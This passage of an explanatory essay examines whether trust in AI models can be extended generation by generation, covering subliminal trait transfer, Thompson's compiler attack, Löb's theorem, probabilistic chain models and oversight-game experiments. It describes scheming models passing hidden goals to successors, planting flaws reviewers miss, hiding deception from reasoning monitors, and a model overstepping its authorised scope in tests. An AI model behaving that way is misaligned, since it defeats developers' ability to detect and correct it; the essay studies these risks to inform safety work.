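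Others doubted the example of the simulated researcher. Some work has to happen in sequence, so many copies working for three months can't in general replace one that works for six, and each copy can pass only limited information to the next. Clymer said he chose the scheme because it is simple to discuss, but he expects developers to train successors mostly on automatically scored tasks and then add some training with scalable oversight. In that case the inductive step depends on whether good behaviour on the automatically scored tasks extends to tasks that nobody can score.

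The most damaging objection is that a model could fail at the job without deceiving anyone. One commenter imagined putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of difficult economic decisions. The musician might do great harm, though the kindness was real, because running an economy takes skills that a musician doesn't need. Building a successor is also a new job for a model, which could be sincere in every test and still misjudge which flaws in its successor are dangerous. Clymer's argument does require the tests to resemble the real work, but he concedes that a realistic test of work equivalent to years of human effort would be expensive.

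### How small each step must be

A small step in capability makes it more likely that generation N can do the research that generation N+1 requires, and that methods which worked on N will still work. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay from Redwood Research, recommends beginning the chain with AI systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety work. Such systems are less likely to scheme than stronger ones, and people can oversee them more easily. They would also be fast enough, since the slowest part would be the months people spend making the first hand-off safe.

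The essay broadens Christiano's basin of attraction, described earlier, into a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI is in this basin if it would make its successors more aligned, wiser and more competent at managing the situation than it is. Corrigibility alone isn't enough, because a corrigible AI with poor judgement could still make a catastrophic choice. The essay proposes that a reasonable target for the first system is the judgement and research ability of top human experts, along with roughly their willingness to apply both.

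Redwood Research guesses that reaching this standard for about a month of work would be harder than extending it from a month to a decade. Given a good start, it tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems then manage the risks at above 90%, even with a lead of only about a month over rival projects. This estimate sets scheming aside as a problem for someone else to solve first. Redwood is only "pretty confident" that something like the basin exists, and says that getting into it might be very hard.

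Capability could also jump just as the chain begins. Research on new problems often provides little data, so an AI that takes over all of it may need to learn from few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. Because an AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, one that learned that efficiently might become vastly superhuman soon afterwards, perhaps in less than a month. The essay treats this as a possibility. If it happened, the first model good enough to begin the chain would be followed almost immediately by one much too far ahead of it.

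Developers can make some steps smaller by assessing models partway through training, or by building models of intermediate size. Intermediate models helped in the 2023 chess experiments on weak-to-strong training. But every extra generation takes time, and a company that fears its competitors will be tempted to skip some.

A small average gap between generations can hide a large gap in a particular ability. Suppose generation N+1 scores 2% higher than generation N on a broad set of benchmarks, but is the first model that can plan a deception without writing any of it down. A developer who had been reading the models' written reasoning to detect deception could no longer rely on that method, and would not learn this from the benchmark scores.

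Bowkis and colleagues point out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. So far, developers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than humans, and the methods may not work on stronger ones. A more capable model also has more ways to misbehave, so its assessors have more to test for. For example, it might be capable of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. If generation N+1 were the first able to do this, every earlier study that assumed it was impossible would become unreliable.

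Generation N's main task in the inductive step is therefore to work out which old methods have stopped working. It can't do this just by applying them, since one that has stopped working may still give a reassuring result.

### Flaws that pass to the next generation

If generation N helps to train generation N+1, it may also pass on a flaw. Ken Thompson described a version of this problem in compilers in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. Programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with the old version, so compilers also form a chain of generations.

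Thompson's attack works as follows:

1. The attacker alters the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker alters it again so that, whenever it translates a compiler, it adds both alterations to the new one.
3. The attacker installs this compiler and restores the original, clean source code.

Anyone who reads the source code will find nothing wrong with it. But the installed compiler will insert the flaw into the next compiler, which will insert it into the one after that.

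The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a remedy called diverse double-compiling. Suppose an engineer suspects compiler A but has its source code and an unrelated compiler, B. The engineer translates A's source code with B, and then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. If A is clean, the result should match A bit for bit, because both came from compilers that follow the same source code. A mismatch is a reason to suspect tampering. The test can work even if B has flaws of its own, as long as B doesn't contain the same trick.

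A scheming model could deliberately copy Thompson's attack by recognising when it was working on its successor. Experiments on subliminal learning show that a trait can also spread without any intention. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a test that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only outputs made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. Then they trained a second copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of these sequences and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

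Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers when given its default system prompt, which says that it is Qwen. A human reading the numbers would have found nothing in them about wolves.

The effect was fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, but disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained the whole model. It was strongest when the add-on was moderately complex. The best setting varied by animal, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect also depended on the opening instruction. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves for one size of add-on (rank 32).

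| Opening instruction in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no instruction | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour, which is reassuring for a developer who trains whole models. But a trait that does get transmitted can be hard to detect in testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 95.7% of answers under one opening instruction and 0.7% under another, so an assessor who used only the second would have found almost no trace of the trait.

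Later work suggests that LoRA doesn't fully explain inherited biases. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that process images. A teacher with a visual preference produced numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a student that started from the same model picked up part of the preference. The transfer could grow as the student trained on more of the labels.

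The natural equivalent of Wheeler's second compiler is a model from another family. However, *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that Draganov and colleagues transferred biases between model families with a simple dataset of concise answers. An early explanation of subliminal learning had implied that an unrelated model would be safe, because it held that teacher and student must start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. None of the defences Draganov's team tried could reliably detect the biases in the data. Gisler, He and Qiu found that a bias can survive faithful paraphrasing and even pass through text that openly contradicts it.

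Wheeler's method also requires an engineer who can read the compiler's source code and knows exactly what a clean result should look like. A model has no readable source code that specifies its aims, and two clean models trained by different companies would still differ in billions of numbers, so developers can compare only the models' behaviour or their verdicts. The developer learns something valuable if a model from another family finds a flaw that generation N missed, but if the two agree, both may have learned the same mistake from similar data.

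### Why an agent can't prove its successor sound

An AI might try to avoid these uncertainties by proving that its successor is safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical system, one agent trusts the next by formally proving that whatever the next one concludes will be true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this in the simplest case, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

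Suppose agent A acts only when its proof system S proves the action is safe. A wants to build agent B, which will also use S and follow the same rule.

1. B will be more capable than A, so A can't predict B's actions and check each one in advance. It needs a general reason to think they will be safe.
2. A knows that B will take an action only if S proves that the action is safe.
3. So A has to prove, for any action B might consider, "if S proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
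4. Löb's theorem states that if S can prove "if S proves P, then P", then S can already prove P.
5. So if A could prove the statement in step 3 for every action, S would prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. Its proofs would then be useless as a guide.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Assume that S proves "if S proves P, then P". Let L be the sentence "if S proves L, then P". If S proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves P. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves P". Combined with the assumption, this gives "if S proves L, then P", which is L. So S proves L, and therefore P.

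A can avoid the obstacle by giving B a weaker proof system that S can prove is reliable. But B must then give its own successor a still weaker system, and so on. Each generation therefore has weaker mathematics than the last, even though developers want it to be more capable.

The obstacle arises even though A and B have good intentions and make no mistakes. But it affects agents that insist on proof, and developers want a well-founded probability that a model is aligned and don't expect to prove it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noting that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents could trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch some first results of that kind for agents that maximize expected value.

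Such an agent can think it 99% likely that its successor's conclusions are true and build it on that basis. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't refute the plan to extend trust one generation at a time. But the agent, or the developer, still needs good grounds for that estimate. A model that judges its successor's reliability by its own standards will miss whatever those standards leave out, much as Roxanne couldn't detect her fuel gauge's faults by checking it against its own readings.

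### How developers use models to assess models now

In the induction, an older model that people already trust assesses a newer one, but in practice developers often use the new model to help assess itself. Anthropic disclosed one such case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with the model in February 2026. Staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluations and analyse the results, partly because they were short of time. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this kind of access to influence how its abilities are measured.

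OpenAI said the same month that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and diagnose its test results. Using the newest model makes sense if it is the best programmer available. But those tests can't justify trusting the model's work on them, so the arrangement is closer to the original circle than to the induction. Human review of the code would help, as would having an older model repeat the analysis.

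People still make the overall judgement. Bowkis and colleagues note that an early safety assessment could even rely implicitly on surveys of research staff, and cite Anthropic's survey on the internal use of Opus 4.6. These surveys draw on people's experience of working with the model, which the model can't easily alter, but staff can report only what they have noticed.

The experiment described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, is closer to the inductive step. But Sonnet 5 did only half of what the step requires. It helped align the newer model, but people chose the audit that measured its success.

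In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The inductive step from generation N to N+1 is safe only if developers can identify a bad N+1 and reject it, as OpenAI did here at some commercial cost.

The case is less informative about models that hide their faults. An AI that oversteps its authority during a test reveals its misbehaviour, whereas the model Clymer worries about would have stayed within its limits until it had a successor to build. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't settle whether the company's researchers may use it, and a model would work on the next generation inside the company.

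## Whether uncertainty grows or shrinks along the chain

Small doubts about each successor can add up to a large doubt about the last one. Call a generation sound if it is honest and competent enough to do what the next step needs from it. Suppose people have made certain that generation 0 is sound, that a sound generation has a 95% chance of producing a sound successor, and that an unsound generation never produces one. Nobody has measured these chances for real models, so they are only illustrations, like every other number here that doesn't come from a named study. Generation 10 is then sound with probability

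0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The result depends heavily on the risk at each link.

| Risk per link | Chance that 10 links hold | Chance that 50 links hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |

Even if ten safety assessments are each correct that a new model has a 99% chance of being sound, there is still about a 10% chance that the chain has broken somewhere. For all ten links to hold with 99% probability, the risk per link would have to be about 0.1%.

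### Risks that shrink and risks that grow

Supporters of automated research hope that the risk will fall, because each generation should be better at alignment research than the last. If it starts at 5% and halves at every link, the risks add up to

5% + 2.5% + 1.25% + … = 10%.

The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances of failure at each step, so even an endless chain would have at least a 90% chance of holding. The actual chance is about 90.3%.

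An endless chain has a nonzero chance of holding only if the risks at its links have a finite sum. If *r* is the risk at a link, the chance that the link holds, 1 − *r*, is at most e^(−*r*). The chance that every link holds is therefore at most e^(−sum of the risks), which falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. This can happen even when the risks shrink. If the risk is 5% at link 1, 5%/2 at link 2, 5%/3 at link 3 and so on, the chain is certain to break eventually. But it may take a very long time, since the first ten links all hold with probability 0.86 and the first thousand with probability 0.69. A developer needs only a limited number of generations, so the total risk over those generations matters more than whether an endless chain would hold.

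The risk could also rise along the chain, since more capable models have more ways to misbehave and the methods that worked on their predecessors may stop working. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles at every link. The first five links would all hold with probability 0.97, which would look like an excellent record, but all ten would hold with probability 0.28, because the tenth link alone has a 51% chance of failing.

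### Chains that can recover

So far an unsound generation has never had a sound successor. Let *a* now be the chance that a sound generation produces a sound successor, *b* the chance that an unsound one does, and *p*(*n*) the probability that generation *n* is sound. Then

*p*(*n*+1) = *a* × *p*(*n*) + *b* × (1 − *p*(*n*)) = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × *p*(*n*).

If *b* is above zero and *a* is below 1, this probability approaches a fixed value,

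*b* / (1 − *a* + *b*).

With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2, the limit is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. With each generation, the probability of soundness moves a quarter of the remaining distance to that limit. Generation 10 has an 81% chance of being sound if the chain starts with a sound model, and a 75% chance if it starts with an unsound one.

*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) describes an old philosophical dispute that the same calculation settles. In 1929 Clarence Irving Lewis argued that probable beliefs must ultimately rest on something certain. If each claim in an endless chain were only probable given the next, he thought, multiplying the probabilities would leave the first claim with a probability of zero. Bertrand Russell argued similarly in 1948. Hans Reichenbach objected that they had left out a term, because a claim can be true even when the reason given for it is false. Russell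 admitted the mistake. Lewis doubted that the extra term would make a difference and challenged Reichenbach to prove it.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the missing proof and illustrate it with a line of bacteria. Suppose a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she didn't. The formula gives a limit of 0.04/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.8 for the probability of the trait, whether or not the first ancestor had it. They call this loss of the first ancestor's influence "fading foundations".

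| Generations between the first ancestor and the bacterium | Result if the first ancestor had the trait with probability 0.70 | Result if that probability was 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.743 | 0.885 |
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.811 |
| 100 | 0.799 | 0.801 |

So an endless regress of merely probable support doesn't have to destroy confidence. If *b* were large enough in a chain of AI models, people wouldn't even need a sound generation 0, which would answer the regress objection outright. Critics therefore have to hold that *b* is close to zero, at least for the failures that matter most. Lewis's multiplication is correct when *b* is zero, but not in general.

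The start also matters when *b* is zero and the risks shrink quickly. In the chain with halving risks, if generation 0 has only a 70% chance of being sound, the chance for later generations can never exceed 70% and settles at about 63%. Atkinson and Peijnenburg class such chains as exceptional cases in which the foundation's influence never fades. A developer who relies on each link being safer than the last therefore still needs a sound first model.

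### Whether an unsound model can have a sound successor

Several things could make *b* positive. An unsound model may be honest but bad at designing experiments, and the people working with it might notice and correct its mistakes. Developers train each new model largely on human writing, so a successor needn't inherit its predecessor's confusions. The successor may also be clever enough to find an error its predecessor made. *b* also includes any tendency of models to return to good behaviour after small disturbances, like the ball in a bowl mentioned earlier.

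Most of these reasons are weak if generation N is scheming. A schemer has a motive to give its successor the same hidden objective, or at least to prevent its developers from giving the successor a better one. It can also choose mistakes that its reviewers are unlikely to find. People might still produce a sound successor by luck, or because the schemer had little influence over the training, but *b* could be very small. With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.01, the limit is about 0.17. After ten links the probability is 0.62, barely above the 0.60 for a chain that can't recover.

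A more realistic model separates schemers from generations that are merely mistaken. Suppose that:

- a sound generation's successor is sound with probability 95%, mistaken with probability 4% and scheming with probability 1%;
- a mistaken generation's successor is sound with probability 30%, mistaken with probability 69% and scheming with probability 1%;
- a scheming generation's successor is always scheming.

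The chance of a sound model is about 80% at generation 10, 53% at generation 50 and 32% at generation 100. For a while the chain seems to recover from its failures, and it does recover from honest mistakes. In the long run it behaves like a chain with a 1% risk of failure per link and no repair. Whether uncertainty grows therefore depends mainly on failures that are hard to reverse, even if they are a small share of the total.

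Recovery also doesn't undo harm. In the chain with a limit of 0.8, on average one generation in five is unsound in the long run, and the chance that the first ten successors are all sound is still only 0.60. If the unsound models are research assistants under close supervision, the developer may lose some months of work. But if one of them has enough power to prevent people from correcting it, they may not get the chance to fix the problem in the next generation.

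The formula's result is also only as accurate as the conditional probabilities put into it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg mostly take these as given, which is reasonable for bacteria because a laboratory can examine thousands of mothers and daughters. They also show how to handle imprecise measurements. If a developer knew only that *a* was between 0.90 and 0.99 and *b* between 0.02 and 0.2, the limit could be anywhere from 17% to 95%.

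Developers can't examine thousands of model generations, and they can't directly observe whether a model is scheming, so they would need alignment research to estimate *a* and *b*. The regress objection can therefore be restated as a question about how anyone could learn these two numbers without relying on the models they describe.

### Catching failures before they spread

The chance that a chain survives improves a great deal if people check each model before letting it work on the next. Return to the chain with a 5% risk per link and no recovery, and suppose that checks catch 80% of the failures and the developer repairs every failure it catches. The remaining risk is 1% per link, so ten links hold with probability

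0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Checks can do this without being perfect, and without proof that a model is aligned. But the developer has to act on the results. At these rates, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one correct alarm in ten links, and each correct alarm would mean delaying or discarding a model that was expensive to train. If a company ignored half the alarms because of competition, the risk per link would rise to 3%, and the chance of ten links without a failure would fall to 0.74.

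The repair must also remove the fault and not just the warning sign, which is the difficulty that Clymer's critic raised.

An average detection rate can also hide which failures get through. Suppose the 5% consists of 4% honest failures and 1% scheming. A check that catches 95% of the honest failures and 20% of the scheming would catch 80% overall, as before. The missed 1% would consist of 0.8 points of scheming and 0.2 points of honest failures, so most of the failures that pass the check would be the kind the chain is least likely to recover from. Developers therefore need to know how well their checks detect scheming, which is much harder to measure than how well they detect honest failures.

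### Measuring the links in games

An experiment with language models gives some idea of how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent this. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

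1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

They then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used the resulting lines to estimate the success of what they call nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the steps' chances of success.

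Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more opportunities to fail. Suppose both roles improve at the same rate as general ability, and an overseer has a 200-point Elo advantage over an opponent of equal ability. Suppose also that the final model is 500 points above the first overseer. With a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, it is only 50 points behind at each, so it wins each with probability 43% and both with probability 18%. With three steps, it wins each with probability 55%, but all three with probability only 16%. Two steps give the highest chance of success in this example, but only slightly higher than one.

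If overseers had a 1,000-point advantage at equal ability, and the final model was 1,000 points above the first, the chance that oversight succeeds at every step would rise from 50% with one step to 95% with six. If they had no advantage at equal ability, one step would be best, because each step would succeed at most half the time and adding steps would lower the overall chance. Small steps between generations therefore help only when overseeing a model is easier than deceiving an overseer of similar ability.

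The table gives Engels and colleagues' estimates for a final model 400 Elo points above the first overseer. A player with that lead wins about 91% of the time. Each estimate uses the best number of steps for that game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
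| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

In debate, a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so 51.7% is close to chance. The success rates fall further as the final model gets stronger. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that the United States requires nuclear reactors to keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year.

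Some of the details are more encouraging. In debate, more capable models were better judges but only about equally successful debaters. In the code game, more capable models did better at planting flaws, but only because their flaws were more likely to work. Their working flaws were no harder for the overseer to find.

These success rates are poor estimates of what would happen at an AI company. The researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and an AI narrator decided who had won the wargames. The code flaws were often obvious to humans. The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue, and they allow no repair after a failed step, so they describe a chain in which *b* is zero. They treat the steps as independent, though Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between steps could make errors worse or better. The estimates are most useful as a method for finding out whether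 overseers have the advantage in a given task.

### When failures share a cause

Suppose two things each fail with probability *r*, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Then

P(both fail) = *r*² + ρ*r*(1 − *r*)

P(both hold) = (1 − *r*)² + ρ*r*(1 − *r*).

Correlation adds the same amount to both. If the two things are checks on the same model, and one success is enough to catch a flaw, the developer cares about the chance that both fail, and correlation makes this worse. If they are links in a chain that needs both, the developer cares about the chance that both hold, and correlation makes this better. With *r* = 10%:

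| Correlation | Both checks miss the flaw | Both links hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

If ten links each have an overall 5% chance of failing, the probability that all ten hold can be anywhere between 50% and 95%. It is 50% if no two links ever fail together and 95% if all ten always fail together.

A more plausible case is a developer who uses the same alignment method for every generation and isn't sure that it works. Suppose there is an even chance that the method carries no risk and that it carries a 10% risk per link. The average risk is still 5%, but the chance that ten links hold is

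0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.67,

compared with 0.60 for independent links. The failures are concentrated in the cases where the method is bad, so more of the chains escape failure altogether.

This benefit is limited because, when failures cluster, a chain that has gone wrong is likely to contain several unsound generations, and there may be no sound model left to notice. The shared cause can also weaken the checks. If generation N builds a flawed successor because it doesn't understand a way models can deceive their developers, it will probably overlook the same thing when it inspects that successor. The 80% detection rate might be accurate for flaws that people planted as a test, while the rate for flaws that generation N introduces is close to zero. The chance that ten links hold would then be nearer to 0.60 than to 0.90.

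### Ten studies, or one study ten times

Each assessment combines many pieces of evidence, and their correlation affects how much confidence the developer should have in a single link. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that the next model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten studies each find nothing suspicious, and each result is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, each one halves the odds:

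(1/4) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4096,

which leaves a probability of about 0.02%. If the other nine only repeat what the first one showed, the odds halve once, to 1 to 8, and the probability is 11%. The developer has the same ten reassuring papers in both cases, but the risk is about 450 times as high in the second.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a case like this in which all ten papers assume that the "persona selection model", a theory about why AI agents behave as they do, is correct. Each paper could be right about everything except that assumption. The mistake would then be in how the developer combined the papers, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time wouldn't find it.

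Doubt about a shared assumption limits what further studies can achieve. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the assumption holds, in which case the ten studies work as independent tests. If it is false, a scheming model passes all of them. The probability that a schemer passes all ten is then

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability of scheming after ten passes is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than the independent calculation suggests. A thousand more studies based on the same assumption would only bring it down to 2.4%. If the developer instead tested the assumption itself and reduced the doubt about it from 10% to 1%, the original ten studies would be enough to bring the probability below 0.3%.

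AI agents can produce studies cheaply, so they could easily make this problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to the agents, the reviewers and the research process. The agents may share weights and training data, or have been trained against the same flawed reward. Human reviewers share biases. Research projects also borrow one another's methods and concepts. Some of these connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internals, but others may be unknown.

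Comparing papers two at a time can miss dependence among their errors. Suppose three papers are each wrong half the time, with four equally likely outcomes: all three are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Any two papers are both wrong a quarter of the time, exactly as if their errors were independent, so an auditor who tested every pair would find no correlation. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, whereas three fully independent papers would all be wrong only an eighth of the time.

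An agent could select a few key papers so that people have fewer connections to consider, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers are important. They also mention Bayesian belief networks, which engineers have proposed for safety cases in other fields. These diagrams show which claims depend on which others, and how strongly. A network makes known dependencies explicit and helps people avoid counting the same evidence twice, but it can't include a dependency nobody has thought of.

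They also propose that an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The developer would score these studies by whether a second agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original papers. People would have much less to read and fewer results to combine. However, if the original papers all depended on the same false assumption, new studies that predicted their conclusions perfectly would depend on it too.

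Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing how well agents predict groups of related events. Developers could score these predictions on questions whose answers later become known, which could show whether an agent tends to treat connected evidence as independent.

### How similar models' mistakes are

One way to get more independent evidence is to use models from different companies. How much this helps depends on how often those models make the same mistakes, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

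Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree often just by being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82%. A standard measure of similarity subtracts this chance agreement:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

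If the models are both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of the questions, more than five times as often as independent models would be. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take into account the models' confidence in each answer.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared the mistakes of 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for chance agreement. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models that had received further training to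 follow instructions, and using a different architecture didn't seem to reduce the similarity much.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right on 41% of the questions and the Llama model on 51%. Preventing a model from judging its own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias if the judge resembles that model.

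The same pattern appeared in weak-to-strong training. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed more from their supervisors'. Some of the gain came from information the supervisor had and the student lacked. For comparison, a copy of each student was trained on correct answers. On questions that this copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student trained on the supervisor's answers was right 42% of the time. If later generations increasingly make the same mistakes, an older model will have less to teach a newer one and less chance of catching its errors.

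Goel and colleagues say these correlations can't show that similarity causes the bias in judging or the smaller gains. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and answering those is very different from judging whether an experiment reveals a model's motives. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Still, the results are a reason not to multiply the error rates of two AI checkers as if they were independent, even when the checkers come from different companies. Developers could measure how often their checkers miss the same planted flaws and use that figure instead. For flaws that nobody knows how to plant, developers would have to guess how often the checkers miss the same ones.

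## Whether the objection would also rule out trusting human researchers

The regress objection sounds about as plausible when applied to human researchers. A developer may rely on a person's research only if it can trust that person. It can trust them only if it knows that they reliably pursue what it intends, even when nobody is checking. It can know this only if it already has a science of human motives. Nobody has such a science, so by this reasoning no developer may rely on human research.

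People rely on one another's research all the time, and much of science and engineering works. Critics therefore say that the objection proves too much, because the same reasoning would rule out trusting human researchers. If that conclusion is false, at least one premise must be wrong. To keep the objection for AI, supporters have to find a relevant difference between human and AI researchers.

### The dispute under Wentworth's essay

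Commenters argued that the reasoning in Wentworth's essay on outsourcing alignment research would also rule out trusting human researchers. Jonathan Paulson wrote that the argument "proves way too much", because most white-collar jobs consist of outsourced intellectual work. He thinks outsourcing succeeds because people can often be confident that work is correct without being able to do it themselves. AI researchers and engineers would be the ones using an AI's ideas about alignment, and reading those ideas would be like reading a paper from another laboratory. The paper might be irrelevant, wrong or even malicious, but it could also contain something they would have struggled to think of.

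Wentworth replied that when outsourcing works, the buyer usually could have done the job or is buying something standardized, such as a simple will. He suspects that in many other cases the real aim is to keep up appearances. He doesn't think buyers are usually protected by their own ability to check. Patients easily mistake placebos for effective treatments, for example, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work.

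Paulson answered that Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone and Boeing's chief executive couldn't design a plane. Wentworth clarified that buyers need to be able to do any individual piece of the work, down to the level of standardized parts, but not all of it. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically could do this and that Cook can't, and said this was a major reason Apple hasn't had a comparable success since Jobs. He expects Boeing's planes to be far from the best possible. That concession helps Paulson, because such planes can still fly, and a developer doesn't need the best possible research assistant either.

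Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that a client can tell that software is slow and buggy without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, and described his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to write an app for tracking customers. His uncle can tell the app is a mess, but he can't recognise a competent programmer in advance, and he can't afford to keep paying for apps until one is good. Noticing a failure helps only if the buyer can try again, and a developer that has deployed a misaligned model may not get a second attempt.

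### Whether humans could succeed where outsourcing fails

A commenter who uses the name DirectedEvolution tried to say exactly when a buyer without expertise can outsource. John F. Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that proved it had landed astronauts on the Moon, and he wouldn't have needed to understand rockets. DirectedEvolution proposed three conditions:

- **Verifiable:** a non-expert can easily tell whether the project has succeeded.
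- **Bounty-compatible:** the buyer can publicly offer a believable and large enough reward for the result.
- **Achievable:** some group of experts can gather the people and resources to do it.

Louis XV had the money to reward whoever invented a smallpox vaccine, but in his time there was no standard way to test whether a medicine worked. DirectedEvolution thinks alignment is in a similar position today.

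He then made the stronger claim that if people can't outsource alignment research to AI, humans can't achieve it either. He argued that people can't trust a solution from anyone unless they have a reliable way to verify it, and that if they do, it doesn't matter who found the solution, except that humans may be harder or easier to motivate than AI systems.

Wentworth disagreed because human expertise isn't static. He accepted that people who now know too little to outsource the problem also know too little to solve it, but he argued that they can check more as they learn more about alignment. DirectedEvolution suggested that people might already be able to verify proposals for how to verify alignment. Wentworth compared this to the client in the comedy sketch hiring someone to design a test for the seven red lines, when she needs to draw some lines on paper herself. By the end, the two mostly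 agreed that where people have no way to check the work, experts will have to develop one themselves.

Wentworth's answer is a good reason for people to study alignment before they delegate it. It doesn't show that delegating to AI is worse than delegating to human experts, since a buyer who knows too little can't judge the human experts either. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes similarly argued that if people are too incompetent to recognise a good idea, a plan in which humans solve alignment is doomed too, so their incompetence is no argument for that plan. Wentworth said the difference was that people who want to outsource the problem usually haven't tried to understand it deeply.

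Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said this didn't describe him. He wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they will be better able to automate it later. He thinks that if today's researchers could succeed with much more time, they could probably also succeed with many roughly human-level AI systems. He said this could fail, for example, if later research needs skills that today's researchers lack or is hard to divide among many workers.

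In a later review of the essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy defended the principle that validating an idea is easier than generating it. If that were mostly false, she wrote, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. That would be a problem even if humans did all the research, because other humans would eventually have to recognise the answer. But Kosoy thinks outsourcing to AI could help only a very cautious developer who moved one step at a time and had safeguards against deception that nobody yet knows how to build.

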